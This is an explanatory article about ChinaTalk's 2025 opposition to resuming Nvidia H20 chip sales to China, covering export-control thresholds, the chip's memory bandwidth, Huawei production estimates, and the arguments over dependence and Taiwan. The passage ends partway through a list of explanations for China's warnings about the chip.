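# ChinaTalk's opposition to resuming Nvidia H20 chip sales to China in 2025

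## What was decided about the H20 in 2025, and what is ChinaTalk?

The H20 is an AI chip that Nvidia, the dominant American designer of such chips, made for the Chinese market. In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling it there. The administration reversed this decision in July, and in August it began granting permission to sell, on the understanding that Nvidia would give the US government 15 percent of the revenue. ChinaTalk, a newsletter and podcast about China and technology, was one of the places where specialists publicly opposed resuming sales. Jordan Schneider, who runs it, also opposed resuming them. His guest Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, said "This chip should not be sold" in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*, an episode of 13 August 2025.

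### Export controls, and the chip Nvidia built around them

An export control bars a company from shipping a listed product to a listed place without a government licence. The US Commerce Department licenses AI chip exports through its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs the controls. Whether the licence requirement amounts to a ban depends on officials, who can approve every application, refuse every one, or not answer, and can switch between these without changing the rules.

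Washington has been tightening its controls on advanced chips for China since 2018, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*. The Biden administration took the big step in October 2022, when it restricted supplies for Chinese supercomputers, the production of chip-making machines, and Chinese factories making advanced chips, according to CSIS's *Insight into the U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Update*. Buyers could still get around those limits by combining a larger number of smaller data-centre chips into something as powerful as the restricted ones. Orrick's *U.S. Expands China-Related Export Controls Regarding Semiconductors and Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* (2023) describes how BIS closed that route in October 2023 by adding a second measure, performance density.

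The 2023 test uses two measures, total processing performance and performance density. Total processing performance is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. A chip that does 300 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers scores 300 × 16 = 4,800. Performance density is that score divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. The strictest controls apply to chips that score 4,800 or more, and to chips that score at least 1,600 and have a density of 5.92 or higher, according to Rhodium Group's *All In US Places a Big Bet with October 17 Controls* (2023). According to its summary of the rule, BIS also extended the licence requirements to more than 40 other countries to make it harder to buy chips elsewhere and resell them to China.

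Both numbers measure arithmetic. Neither measures memory, and the H20 exists because of that omission.

Developers use AI chips for training and inference. Training builds a model by processing a huge amount of data and adjusting the model's internal numbers, which takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. Inference runs the finished model to produce answers. A language model writes its answer a small piece at a time, and the chip has to read the model's numbers from memory again for each piece, so it often spends more time waiting for memory than calculating. Memory bandwidth, the speed at which a chip can read and write its memory, then limits how fast the chip can produce answers. The fastest memory for this purpose is high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which manufacturers stack in layers and mount right beside the processor. The three companies making HBM in August 2025 were SK Hynix and Samsung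 in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

Nvidia reduced the H20's processing power to below the 2023 thresholds, then gave the chip some of the best memory in the world. Heim called this a "neat trick" and said that when a government sets a threshold, new chips tend to appear just below it. The H20 was weak for training but strong for inference, and much of the later argument is about how strong. Buyers also got CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. Most AI developers have built their tools on it, which makes switching to another company's chips slow and expensive.

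*Back to the Future*, a July 2025 Rhodium Group note on the reversal, dates the H20's introduction to late 2023. Heim put it at the start of 2024, a couple of months after the new limits. Nvidia sold the chip to China through 2024 without needing a licence. Heim said many Biden officials wanted to act, but disagreements and competing interests slowed them and they ran out of time.

### From the April letter to the August licences

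On 9 April 2025 the government told Nvidia that H20 exports to China now needed a licence. It used an "is-informed" letter, which lets BIS impose a requirement on a particular company immediately, without first publishing a regulation. Three months later, Rhodium Group noted that BIS had not issued a final rule.

Because of the letter, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock it could no longer expect to sell and supplies it had already committed to buy (Nvidia, 2025). Before the letter arrived, it had sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s that quarter, about a tenth of its quarterly revenue of $44.1 billion.

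It is not entirely clear why the administration did this. Heim says officials thought the chip was too good. But 9 April was also the day the United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent, shortly after China had added seven rare earths to its export control list. Rhodium Group distinguishes "foundational" controls, which are meant to hold back China's chip industry for the long term, from "transactional" ones, which are meant to be traded away, and asks which kind applied to the H20. Officials gave contradictory answers. After trade talks in London, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told the Senate that the United States would not trade chips for rare earths. In July, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick suggested that it had, and administration officials claimed for the first time that the April ban had always been a bargaining chip. That claim fits the April timing, but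 it deserves some suspicion because officials made it only after the reversal.

The reversal came quickly. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, met President Trump at the White House on 10 July. On 14 July Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again, that the government had assured it "that licenses will be granted", and that it hoped to start deliveries soon. Semafor's *Nvidia resumes sale of AI chips to China* (2025) attributed the change largely to the company's pleas, and noted that it covered only the H20. Nvidia still could not sell its most advanced chips to China.

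The decision to resume sales had a policy argument behind it as well as lobbying. Under the Biden approach, which Rhodium Group calls "freeze-in-place", the government sets a fixed ceiling on the chips China may buy, so the gap between those chips and the best American ones widens as American chips improve. Trump officials argued that a fixed ceiling would hand the Chinese market to Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, as soon as Huawei could match it. Their alternative was in effect a "sliding scale", on which Nvidia may sell better chips to China as Huawei's improve. Better chips could therefore follow the H20, which helps explain why a decision about one second-rate training chip drew so much attention.

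Officials began reviewing applications in late July. Huang met Trump again on 6 August, and on 8 August the Commerce Department started issuing licences, according to a Financial Times report. Two days later, Lowenkron and Sasso (2025) reported in *Nvidia, AMD agree to pay US 15% of China chip sale revenue* that Nvidia would pay the US government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales in China. AMD, an American competitor, would pay the same share of its China revenue from a comparable chip, the MI308.

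Trump said at a news conference on 11 August that he had asked for 20 percent, Huang had asked for 15, and they had settled on 15. OPB's *Trump says Nvidia will hand the U.S. 15% of its H20 chip* (2025) quotes him as saying he wanted a payment "because I'm giving you a release." He also called the H20 obsolete, which Heim disputed two days later. The payment itself drew objections, apart from the question of whether China should have the chips.

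The licence requirement imposed in April 2025 stayed in force, so "release" overstates what Nvidia got. Heim told ChinaTalk that the administration could have fully reversed course by removing the requirement, but had only granted licences under it. Nvidia could sell the H20 freely until April, but from August it could sell only to particular customers, and only as long as officials kept approving the sales.

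On 27 August, Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in the company's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025) that some Chinese customers had received licences but that Nvidia had not shipped any H20s under them. The government had published no regulation on the 15 percent, and officials had only "expressed an expectation" that they would receive it. Kress thought H20 sales of $2 billion to $5 billion were possible in the following quarter if the political obstacles cleared, but left them out of the company's forecast. So when ChinaTalk's guests argued in August about resuming sales, they were arguing about permission to sell chips that had not yet shipped.

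### ChinaTalk and its record on the H20

ChinaTalk describes itself as "a hybrid think tank and media outlet" on China and emerging technology. Schneider is its founder and editor-in-chief. It began as ChinaEconTalk, a podcast he hosted from Beijing, alongside a newsletter of translated Chinese articles about technology, as DigiChina's *Jordan Schneider* records. He has a master's degree in economics from Peking University and has worked for the Chinese video company Kuaishou, the hedge fund Bridgewater and the political risk consultancy Eurasia Group. He was also a senior analyst of Chinese technology at Rhodium Group and a fellow at the Center for a New American Security, according to UNAM's *Jordan Schneider*. (Rhodium's July note, a useful source on the H20 reversal, therefore comes from a former employer of his.)

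His intended audience is policymakers. ChinaTalk claims thousands of senior officials and business leaders among its readers, including White House staff and congressional aides, though this claim comes from a pitch to advertisers and may be somewhat inflated. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz reposted the August episode two days later as *H20s to China + 15% with Chris Miller and Lennart Heim* (2025). Lawfare, a website on law and national security, also carries the podcast but has no editorial control over it.

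ChinaTalk lists the AI company Anthropic among its past funders. Chris Miller, the author of *Chip War* and the other guest on the 13 August episode, noted there that Anthropic had been vocal in opposing chip sales to China. The list gives no dates, so it's unclear whether the grant came before or after the H20 dispute. The funding is relevant when weighing ChinaTalk's case, though nothing suggests that it shaped what Schneider said.

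Four episodes make up most of the record:

- 18 April 2025: a discussion of Trump's semiconductor policy with Bill Reinsch, a trade specialist at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), and Jay Goldberg, who writes the chip industry blog Digits to Dollars. They recorded it nine days after the letter to Nvidia.
- 13 August: the emergency episode with Heim and Miller, which is by far the fullest treatment.
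- 14 August: Schneider (2025), in *Transistor Radio*, talked about export controls and the newly released GPT-5 with four guests whom the show notes call only Jon, Doug, Dylan and Wei.
- 24 August: Schneider (2025), in *Second Breakfast*, his new defence podcast, took up the "Silicon Shield", the idea that China's reliance on Taiwanese chips protects Taiwan from invasion. ChinaTalk names the guests as Tony Stark, Justin McIntosh and Eric Robinson.

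The last of these relates only indirectly to the H20. The technology analyst Ben Thompson had been arguing that China would be less likely to attack Taiwan if it depended on chips made there, including the H20. Schneider rejects this argument in his show notes, writing "I don't buy Silicon Shield", and ChinaTalk's *Launching our Defense Podcast!* calls the shield "such an inane concept".

In Lawfare's *ChinaTalk* listing for the summer of 2025, the H20 appears in episode titles only in August, even though the reversal happened in July. The chip may well have come up in passing in an episode about something else. ChinaTalk does not seem to have published a formal editorial on the sales, so its "position" is what particular people said in conversation. Heim opposed the sales outright but granted that the other side had fair arguments. Schneider argued on Heim's side. Miller mostly asked the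 questions and laid out where the two camps disagreed.

Schneider's view predates the deal he criticised in August. In the April conversation, published as ChinaTalk's *Trump's Semis Trade Policy*, he complained that the ban had taken far too long and had left two larger gaps open. One was Huawei's access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures the world's most advanced chips. Huawei was not supposed to have its AI chips made there, but it had obtained the core components of its Ascend chips from TSMC through two little-known Chinese design firms, Sophgo and PowerAir, as Rhodium Group recounts. The other gap was chip-making equipment. Foreign suppliers such as ASML and Tokyo Electron could still service the machines that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, needed for its advanced production.

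Schneider called it a "worst-case scenario" to block the H20 while Huawei could still get chips from TSMC, or from SMIC's foreign machines. Blocking the H20 would remove Huawei's strongest competitor from the Chinese market, and Huawei would have both the customers and the means to supply them. Supporters of the sales would raise a similar worry in July. Goldberg had made the same point minutes earlier, warning that Chinese firms would fill any market Nvidia left and that nobody would dislodge them afterwards. Schneider drew the opposite conclusion, that the other gaps should be closed too. He was also fairly impressed by Huawei, and said its new server rack was approaching the capability of Blackwell, Nvidia's best generation of chips at the time.

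Goldberg suggested giving BIS a thousand more inspectors. Reinsch, who had lobbied Congress for more enforcement money, doubted it would come and thought people were judging the controls by the wrong standard. He compared them to efforts to limit Iran's nuclear programme. If Iran needs 100,000 centrifuges, he said, a policy of letting it have none will fail, but a government can hold it to 25,000, at five times the price and over ten years instead of three.

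## Why did ChinaTalk's guests think the H20 was worth withholding?

Trump defended releasing the H20 by arguing that China would gain almost nothing from it. He called it "an old chip" and said Huawei already had one that did the same thing. Heim disagreed on ChinaTalk, saying that the H20 looks obsolete only if you ignore its memory, and that Huawei could neither match that memory nor make enough chips to replace the H20.

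### A slow chip with fast memory

The H20 is usually compared with the H100, an Nvidia chip that started shipping in 2022 and that US rules keep out of China. Heim said the H20 has about a seventh of the H100's computing power, which matches the published figures. Wccftech's *NVIDIA’s China-Compliant H20 GPU Has 41% Fewer Cores & 28% Lower Performance* lists the H20 at 148 trillion operations a second (148 teraflops) on 16-bit numbers, and SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* lists the H100 at 989. But the H20 has more memory bandwidth, at 4 terabytes per second compared with 3.35 for the H100. Heim said this is because Nvidia put six units of HBM on the H20 and only five on the H100.

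The H20 reads memory a quarter faster than Huawei's Ascend 910C, which reads it at 3.2 terabytes per second. Trump had a point about arithmetic, because the 910C is far faster at it than the H20. In ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment*, Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at Biden's National Security Council, put the 910C's stated performance a little below the H100's, but suspected that it does quite a bit worse in practice.

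Which chip specification matters depends on the job. A language model handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. When a user sends a question, the chip can process all its tokens together, so it reads the model's numbers from memory once and does a lot of arithmetic with them. When the chip generates the answer, it has to read those numbers again for each token, because each token depends on the ones before it.

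A hypothetical model of 30 billion 16-bit numbers fills 60 gigabytes. For each token, an H20 needs 15 milliseconds to read the model from memory but only 0.4 milliseconds to do the arithmetic, at about two operations per number. With one user, the chip therefore spends nearly all its time waiting for memory. An H100 would need 18 milliseconds to read the model, so it would produce tokens more slowly despite having almost seven times the computing power.

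Real services narrow that advantage by answering many users at once, because the chip then reads the model once for all of them. In this example, the H20 would reach the limit of its computing power at about 37 users and the H100 at nearly 300. But the chip also keeps a separate record of each conversation and rereads it for every token, so memory matters more again as answers get longer.

Heim argued that the H20 had become more useful since its launch because reasoning models write very long answers. These models work through a problem in text before replying, so a question that once took a few hundred tokens may take thousands. He said the chip is "amazing at" this kind of work.

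Training reasoning models also involves inference. Developers improve these models by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many problems, software scores the attempts, and the developer adjusts the model to favour what worked. Generating the attempts is inference, and it uses most of the computing, according to *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, an analysis from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025). A chip that is bad at conventional training can therefore still help build the next model.

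Heim granted that controls aimed only at training were still working, but he doubted that a government could target controls so precisely in a field that changes this fast. The rise of reasoning models after the 2023 rules is a fairly good example. Heim also mentioned rumours of an H20E with the H20's computing power but bandwidth of at least 5 terabytes per second. Citing the Financial Times, he said a new chip would have to stay below 1.4 terabytes per second to escape the licence requirement. If so, officials had already decided that bandwidth mattered, and the H20 had nearly three times the permitted bandwidth.

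### A million H20s against 200,000 Ascends

Heim thought the number of chips sold mattered far more than their quality. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, an under secretary at the Commerce Department, told Congress that Huawei could make just 200,000 Ascend chips that year, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025). Heim compared this with projections that Nvidia would sell China a million H20s. For him, selling a few thousand H20s, or even 200,000, would have been a "vastly different debate." If he could ask officials for one thing, he said, it would be to reduce the number sold.

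The comparison is easy to work through, if we assume that all 200,000 Ascends are 910Cs:

- **Memory bandwidth:** a million H20s at 4 terabytes per second provide 4 million in total. The Ascends, at 3.2 each, provide 640,000. The H20s supply 6.25 times as much.
- **Computing power:** a million H20s at 148 teraflops provide 148 million. The Ascends would match that if each managed 740 teraflops, which is three-quarters of an H100 and roughly in line with McGuire's description of the 910C.

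On these numbers, the sales would double the computing power that China gained from the two sources that year and multiply the memory bandwidth by about seven. These increases might be acceptable to someone worried only about conventional training, but probably not to someone worried about inference.

This calculation uses paper specifications, which understate the H20s' value. Heim said Huawei's chips overheat and have immature software, while H20 buyers can keep using Nvidia's software. But Chinese companies were also getting Nvidia chips from smugglers and building data centres in Malaysia, so the H20s would have added proportionally less to the total computing power available to them. The calculation also depends heavily on Kessler's figure. Huawei's output varies with its yield, the share of chips that work, which outsiders can only estimate.

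### How many chips did Huawei make?

Less than a month after the episode, Patel and colleagues called the 200,000 figure "significantly off the mark" and estimated that Huawei would ship 805,000 Ascends in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs.

On ChinaTalk that autumn, McGuire defended Kessler's estimate of 200,000 chips. He cited a report that Huawei would double its output to 600,000 in 2026, inferred that it was making about 300,000 in 2025, and considered that close enough. But KrASIA's *Huawei plans to double chip output in 2026* reported that the 600,000 covered only the 910C, while Kessler's estimate covered all Ascend chips. McGuire did acknowledge "legitimate uncertainty". In December he tested a figure of 800,000 in the Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI Chip Deficit*. He described it as double the highest public estimate, although Patel and colleagues had published almost the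 same number in September. He calculated that even at that level, Huawei would produce only about 5 percent of Nvidia's total computing power in 2025.

The research group Epoch AI also estimated 800,000 for 2025 in a 2026 analysis that takes some of its memory figures from SemiAnalysis. Kessler's figure was probably too low by a factor of about four.

This seriously weakens the quantity argument as Heim made it. With 653,000 910Cs, Huawei's total bandwidth comes to about 2.1 million terabytes per second, so a million H20s would supply a little under twice as much, rather than six times. Huawei's chips would also have more than three times the total computing power of the H20s.

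Part of the argument still holds, because Patel and colleagues traced Huawei's 2025 output to foreign parts. These were more than 2.9 million processor dies (the pieces of silicon that do the computing) from TSMC, and 13 million stacks of HBM that Chinese buyers had obtained, mostly before US controls took effect at the end of 2024. Samsung shipped seven million of those stacks in the month between the announcement of the controls and their enforcement. Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile to run out and Huawei's output to fall, because they thought Chinese-made HBM would be enough for only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs in 2026.

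It seems to have risen instead. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million chips. But half of those are 950PRs, which Huawei appears to have built around cheaper, slower memory. The 950PR's memory bandwidth is 1.6 terabytes per second, half the 910C's. Another 430,000 are 910Cs that use up stockpiled foreign HBM, and there is enough Chinese-made HBM for only about 240,000 chips. So Patel and colleagues were wrong about the total but close on the memory, and Huawei coped with the shortage largely by making a chip that is worse at inference.

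Huawei now has something like the equivalent Trump described. The Ascend 950DT, due in the last quarter of 2026, has the same memory bandwidth as the H20, 4 terabytes per second, and much more computing power. Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 320,000 of them in 2026. DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI lab, plans to put at least 160,000 of them in a single data centre, according to The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026). Huawei recently raised the chip's price by 60 percent and told customers that components were scarce.

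Heim's numbers were off, but he was right that China wanted far more chips than Huawei could make. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion, based on orders from companies including Alibaba and ByteDance, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue* (2026). Epoch AI estimates Huawei's 2026 output at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's, measured in computing power.

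### Why Heim worried more about memory and machines

Heim thought there were worse things to sell China than H20s. China had reportedly asked for access to HBM in the trade talks, and he said that if he were running China, he would ask for HBM before H20s.

An H20 is a finished product, and AI chips improve so quickly that Heim expected nobody to be discussing the H20 in five or six years. HBM would go into Huawei's own chips and make them better, so they could eventually compete with American chips in emerging markets.

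A million H20s contain six million stacks of HBM. Huawei uses about eight stacks on each 910C, so the same number sold separately could equip about 750,000 of those chips. At 740 teraflops each, they would have nearly four times the computing power of the million H20s. Huawei would also need enough dies, but Patel and colleagues thought it could get them. They estimated that without the HBM shortage, Huawei's 2026 output could have exceeded five million 910Cs.

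When Schneider asked which relaxations would worry him most, McGuire also put HBM first, followed by chip-making equipment. Heim spoke most strongly about equipment, saying he would probably have a heart attack if he saw news that China was getting ASML's extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuit patterns. With good enough machines, China could produce its own advanced chips year after year, without needing permission for each batch. McGuire (2025) told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that equipment controls were the "single most decisive leverage point" in the technology competition. Epoch AI expects SMIC, which lacks the most advanced machines, to fit only about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC through 2030.

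Heim conceded that if some controls have to go, it makes sense for AI chips to go first, which would make the H20 an obvious thing to give up. But the layers in the ranking overlap. When Trump approved the H200, a much stronger Nvidia chip, in December 2025, Dmitri Alperovitch of the think tank Silverado Policy Accelerator told ChinaTalk that the sale undermined the HBM ban because the chip comes with HBM. The H20 does too, so selling it has the same effect. The ban on HBM sold separately was still in place in September 2026, according to The Straits Times.

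### Would China's military use them?

Schneider also cared about who would use the chips. In the August episode, he cited a Business Insider report that part of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) had issued a public tender for H20s. He said he "used to be more sanguine" about this sort of thing.

Even if the army bought no chips itself, he thought it "preposterous" to suppose that the Chinese government couldn't use data centres on its own territory, where the United States can't switch the chips off. He recalled reports that China's Ministry of State Security had used engineers from Alibaba and ByteDance to organise stolen files on Americans with security clearances. Heim added that because people can use chips remotely, American officials couldn't tell whether the PLA was using a chip even if they knew it was at Tencent.

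In a later interview, McGuire said the Chinese military might use the chips for logistics, cyberattacks and autonomous drones. Thousands of drones constantly querying an AI model would need very large inference clusters, and the H20 is good at inference.

In Schneider's account, Nvidia's Jensen Huang played down the risk by arguing that China's military would get the chips it needed anyway and was too sophisticated to rely on American technology for sensitive work. Schneider called it "ludicrous" that AI should be "transformative for every field except for the military".

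This is a fair criticism of Nvidia's sales pitch, but it doesn't quite answer Huang, because the PLA could find AI enormously useful and still distrust American chips. Alperovitch had a better reply. He argued that Chinese agencies have a particular reason to want chips inside China, since they can't put classified data on public clouds in Malaysia. Schneider's argument requires only that the PLA be eager for Nvidia chips. Michael Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, said in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Future of U.S. Chip Controls in the Global Tech Race* that research by Georgetown University's CSET and others suggested that it was, but that it would not rely on them exclusively.

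Huang's other claim, that the military will get its chips anyway, is harder to dismiss. A unit that needs a few hundred chips can buy Ascends or smuggled Nvidia hardware, and withholding a million H20s would mostly deprive civilian companies. The military argument for withholding them is stronger if the PLA wants to run AI on a huge scale, but we can't determine from one tender whether it does.

Reporting from July 2026 casts doubt on whether Nvidia could keep its civilian and military customers apart. Noah Berman of The Wire China found procurement records showing that more than two dozen Chinese companies and institutions that Nvidia calls "partners" had also sought to supply organisations linked to the PLA. In one case the customer was a PLA unit. Some of the military contracts included Nvidia components, though The Wire China's summary doesn't specify H20s or give quantities. SinoInfo,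 a Beijing reseller and one of the partners, posted a letter in which an Nvidia executive approved its sales, subject to restrictions on who could use the products. Just below the letter, SinoInfo listed its own partners, including one of China's largest missile manufacturers.

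## Would H20 sales have kept China dependent on American technology?

Supporters of the sales thought that China would get AI chips from somewhere, and that the United States would be better off if they came from Nvidia. Miller said on ChinaTalk that both sides wanted the United States to lead in AI, but one wanted to limit China's computing power and the other wanted to get China "addicted" to American AI technology, a phrase he attributed to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. Miller thought the main questions were how dependent China was willing to become and whether the United States could exploit that dependence later.

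### The case for selling

The dependence would come mainly from CUDA. Developers who keep using CUDA aren't finding the faults in Huawei's software or building tools for it. Huawei also loses sales that would help fund the design of its next chip. Cutting China off from Nvidia has the opposite effect, because companies that would never have chosen Huawei become its customers and help it improve.

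Jensen Huang made this case for years. In April 2026 he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that conceding the Chinese market would be "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). In *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness*, published in his newsletter Stratechery in February 2025, Ben Thompson wrote that the chip bans were forcing China to develop an alternative to CUDA, which he thought worried Nvidia in addition to the lost revenue.

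In an April 2025 conversation with ChinaTalk, Jay Goldberg gave the most detailed account of how this might happen. Besides Huawei, China had 20 to 30 companies designing AI chips, none of them exceptional yet but all improving. He expected them to follow the path of China's makers of analog chips, the simple components that handle power and signals. Chinese tariffs had just made American analog chips much more expensive, while Chinese companies were adding a lot of capacity. Cash from new customers would pay for the Chinese companies' research, and they would become permanent global competitors about five years earlier than otherwise. Goldberg considered Nvidia's fear of the same thing legitimate.

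Bill Reinsch partly agreed. He said China had already been moving towards self-sufficiency for a decade, so export controls hadn't changed its strategy, but they had sped it up.

### Would Chinese companies have stayed with Nvidia?

Heim called the market-share argument fair but didn't think the strategy would work, because developing a chip industry is "an existential priority for China". Nvidia's sales might delay Huawei a little, but they would also supply China with computing power while Huawei caught up, which Heim thought would help China switch to domestic chips.

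He also doubted that Huawei's progress depended on selling AI chips. Most chips are not AI chips, and manufacturers usually try out their most advanced processes on phones. SMIC would therefore keep improving by making processors for Huawei's phones, and Huawei could later use the better process for AI. This is a good answer about manufacturing, but it doesn't cover software. Heim granted that Huawei's AI software would be worse if fewer people used it.

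He treated leaving CUDA as a painful step that a company takes only once. Google had already moved to chips of its own design. Dmitri Alperovitch went further, telling ChinaTalk in December 2025 that "chips aren't cocaine". He said Google, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta were all moving off CUDA. He ranked Claude and Gemini as the two best AI models and said they had reportedly been trained on Amazon's and Google's chips. He claimed that American companies had switched in months and that Chinese ones would switch to Huawei in "days or weeks".

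That seems too optimistic. Google had been investing in its chips for a decade, as Thompson noted, and AMD's poor software had held back its good hardware for much longer. But Heim's argument doesn't depend on a quick switch. If it takes three years, China still ends up independent, and the United States gains at most three years of leverage.

Schneider thought buyers would limit their dependence without prompting from Beijing, because they knew that "this door could be closed at any time". Heim reminded him that the United States had already closed it. He said the big Chinese cloud companies were buying Huawei's Ascend chips alongside Nvidia's for this reason. Miller suggested they might be buying Ascends to please the government and leaving them "in the closet", which would do little for Huawei's software. Nobody on the episode had data showing whether the companies were using the chips.

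Schneider also distrusted Nvidia's evidence. Huang had been saying that US restrictions had cut Nvidia's share of the Chinese market from 95 percent to 50. Schneider said the company had never published the numbers behind this, and that a falling share doesn't prove that rivals are growing. If Nvidia made 95 of every 100 sales and then lost 90 of them, its share would drop to 50 percent even though its rivals still sold only five chips.

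Nvidia sold $4.6 billion worth of H20s in less than a quarter in early 2025. Huawei's AI chip revenue for the whole of 2025 was about $7.5 billion, so Nvidia was probably still well ahead of Huawei when the April ban took effect. Sales by other Chinese chip designers could narrow the gap.

H20s probably wouldn't have taken many sales from Huawei in 2025, because Huawei seems to have been able to sell every chip it made. Competition might still have lowered its prices. Huawei was still short of components in 2026. Heim said that if he ran the Chinese government, he would have companies buy every chip Huawei could produce and then meet the remaining demand with Nvidia's. Under that policy, a million H20s would add to China's computing power and cost Huawei almost nothing. Goldberg's warning about an empty market applies fully only once Huawei can make enough chips to fill it.

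Heim and Schneider also objected that chips are a poor way to spread American influence. Heim said that chips come with no values or constraints, and that the owner can run anything on them. Schneider compared selling chips without American cloud services or models to selling the axles rather than the car. Miller added that the sales might weaken American AI firms, because restricting chips hurts Nvidia but helps those firms by weakening their Chinese competitors.

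### Leicht's case for leaving China's inference alone

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, argued for the sales in *A Strategic Case for H20 Chip Exports* without relying on the claim that they would keep China dependent on American technology. He argued that blocking the H20 would change the purpose of American controls. Since 2022 they had aimed to stop China from developing the most advanced AI, and American officials had repeatedly told China that they weren't trying to hold back its economy. China's plans centre on using AI throughout its economy, which requires a lot of inference, a task the H20 does well. If Washington restricted inference chips, Beijing could reasonably conclude that its economic growth was now the target, and wonder what would be next.

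According to Leicht, this matters because the United States is already winning. It leads in models and chips, and the contest is mostly commercial, with little sabotage and no secret state-run projects. China accepts this partly because it can still deploy AI. If that changed, it might sabotage American AI work, start a state-run programme, extend its controls on rare materials, or even speed up its plans for Taiwan. Leicht said he didn't know which of these China would choose, but he thought it would probably respond in some way.

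He also made a narrower version of the dependence argument. He agreed with Heim that exports would barely affect SMIC's progress, but argued that as long as Chinese companies ran their models on Nvidia chips, they would put off the slow work of designing Chinese chips, software and models to fit one another. He doubted that the extra inference was worth much to China in the meantime, so he thought the delay could be a good trade for the United States.

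The argument is weakest where it separates running AI from developing it. Leicht acknowledged that H20s can improve existing models through reinforcement learning, but maintained that China couldn't build a competitive frontier model with H20s alone. China also had other chips, however, and as he noted, a company that gets H20s can move its smuggled training chips from inference back to training. He thought limiting China's total computing power might be the right response, but that nobody could present it to Beijing as a narrow measure.

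Heim proposed renting China computing power instead. Chinese companies could legally use American cloud services, and the United States would still make money but could cut off a customer linked to the military. Leicht liked the idea but didn't expect it to reassure Beijing, since no government wants to run its economy on data centres that a rival can switch off. He is probably right, but Beijing's caution also counts against the addiction strategy. A data centre full of H20s would keep running after a new ban, but its owner couldn't expand it or replace failed chips.

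Leicht raised what may be the best objection to his own case. China wants to export a complete AI system that has to use Chinese chips, but it is unlikely to send many of those chips abroad while its own companies are short of them. Each H20 that Nvidia sells to China therefore frees roughly one comparable Huawei chip for export. The Trump administration wanted the world to adopt American AI, so H20 sales would help create the competitor it most wanted to avoid. Leicht ended up unsure whether the H20 sales were a good idea.

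### Would Taiwanese chips make war less likely?

Thompson supported chip sales for a different reason, the "Silicon Shield" theory. It holds that China has an incentive to avoid a war over Taiwan as long as it needs TSMC's factories there, because a war would probably destroy them. Thompson argued that American restrictions were removing that incentive as China learned to manage with SMIC and Huawei, while the American AI industry depended completely on TSMC.

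Thompson also thought that China had been content to wait because its military and industrial advantages grew every year. Waiting would become dangerous, he argued, if the United States were about to develop AI that mattered in war and China couldn't do the same. In *TSMC Risk*, a January 2026 Stratechery article, he pointed out that China could halt American progress without invading, by destroying TSMC's factories with missiles.

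He wanted to go far beyond H20 sales, letting China buy Nvidia's best chips and Huawei manufacture at TSMC. He also wanted to close the gaps in the controls on chip-making equipment so that Chinese factories couldn't replace Taiwanese ones. He conceded that this would "unleash China in terms of AI", and called parts of his plan distasteful and even dangerous. The H20 decision was a small step toward this plan, and in August 2025 a Stratechery summary said overall chip policy was heading the right way.

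Schneider thought access to AI chips would be "about the 12th thing" on a Chinese leader's mind when deciding whether to go to war. He gave far more weight to domestic politics, the reliability of the army, events in Taipei, and the willingness of the United States and Japan to fight. He also saw no reason for China to treat a chip shortage as permanent, since it had moved up from simple to advanced products in other industries despite obstacles. When Heim said he accepted the Taiwan argument "on the margin", Schneider agreed that it might matter a little.

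Miller and Heim added that China would depend on Taiwan with or without the H20. Most of the advanced chips China gets from Taiwan are for phones and PCs, and Heim said almost every Chinese company except Huawei could still have such chips made at TSMC. Miller also doubted that Xi Jinping thought AI would decide the future, because SMIC was still using its advanced production capacity to make large numbers of phone chips.

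These replies deal well with the idea that China would spare Taiwan to keep buying AI chips, but they are less convincing against the argument about timing. A leader who fears permanent military inferiority has a much larger worry than a shortage of chips, and Schneider called it an open question how far AI would change the military balance. He suggested that a big American lead might deter China because its leaders would see no chance of winning. That is plausible once the lead exists, but Thompson was worried about the years before, when China could still prevent it. Anyone who wants to withhold chips because AI will transform warfare has to take this risk seriously.

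But H20s would do little to reduce it. Thompson's argument about timing requires China to have parity in frontier AI, which H20s wouldn't provide. Beijing has also shown little interest in the dependence he wanted to restore.

### China's warnings about the H20

Chinese officials began to criticise the H20 soon after the United States reversed course in July 2025. About a week later, by Schneider's account, the Ministry of State Security warned the public about spying through foreign-made chips. About ten days after that, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia's representatives over the risk that someone could control or disable the chips remotely. On 9 August, state television reported on possible backdoors in the H20, citing work by Tim Fist of the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank.

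State media also said the chip wasted energy. China's planning agency wanted AI chips to perform at least half a trillion operations a second per watt, and the H20 performed 0.37 trillion. Heim replied that the chip was inefficient for training but far more efficient than any Huawei chip at inference. He said Chinese companies had ignored the energy guidance and were buying millions of H20s.

Miller offered three explanations for the warnings, which could all be true at once:

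- The security services were paranoid. Congress was discussing the Chip Security Act, which would require chips to verify their location, and this had made them more so. (Heim said they had misunderstood the bill, which was meant to catch smuggling through countries such as Malaysia.)
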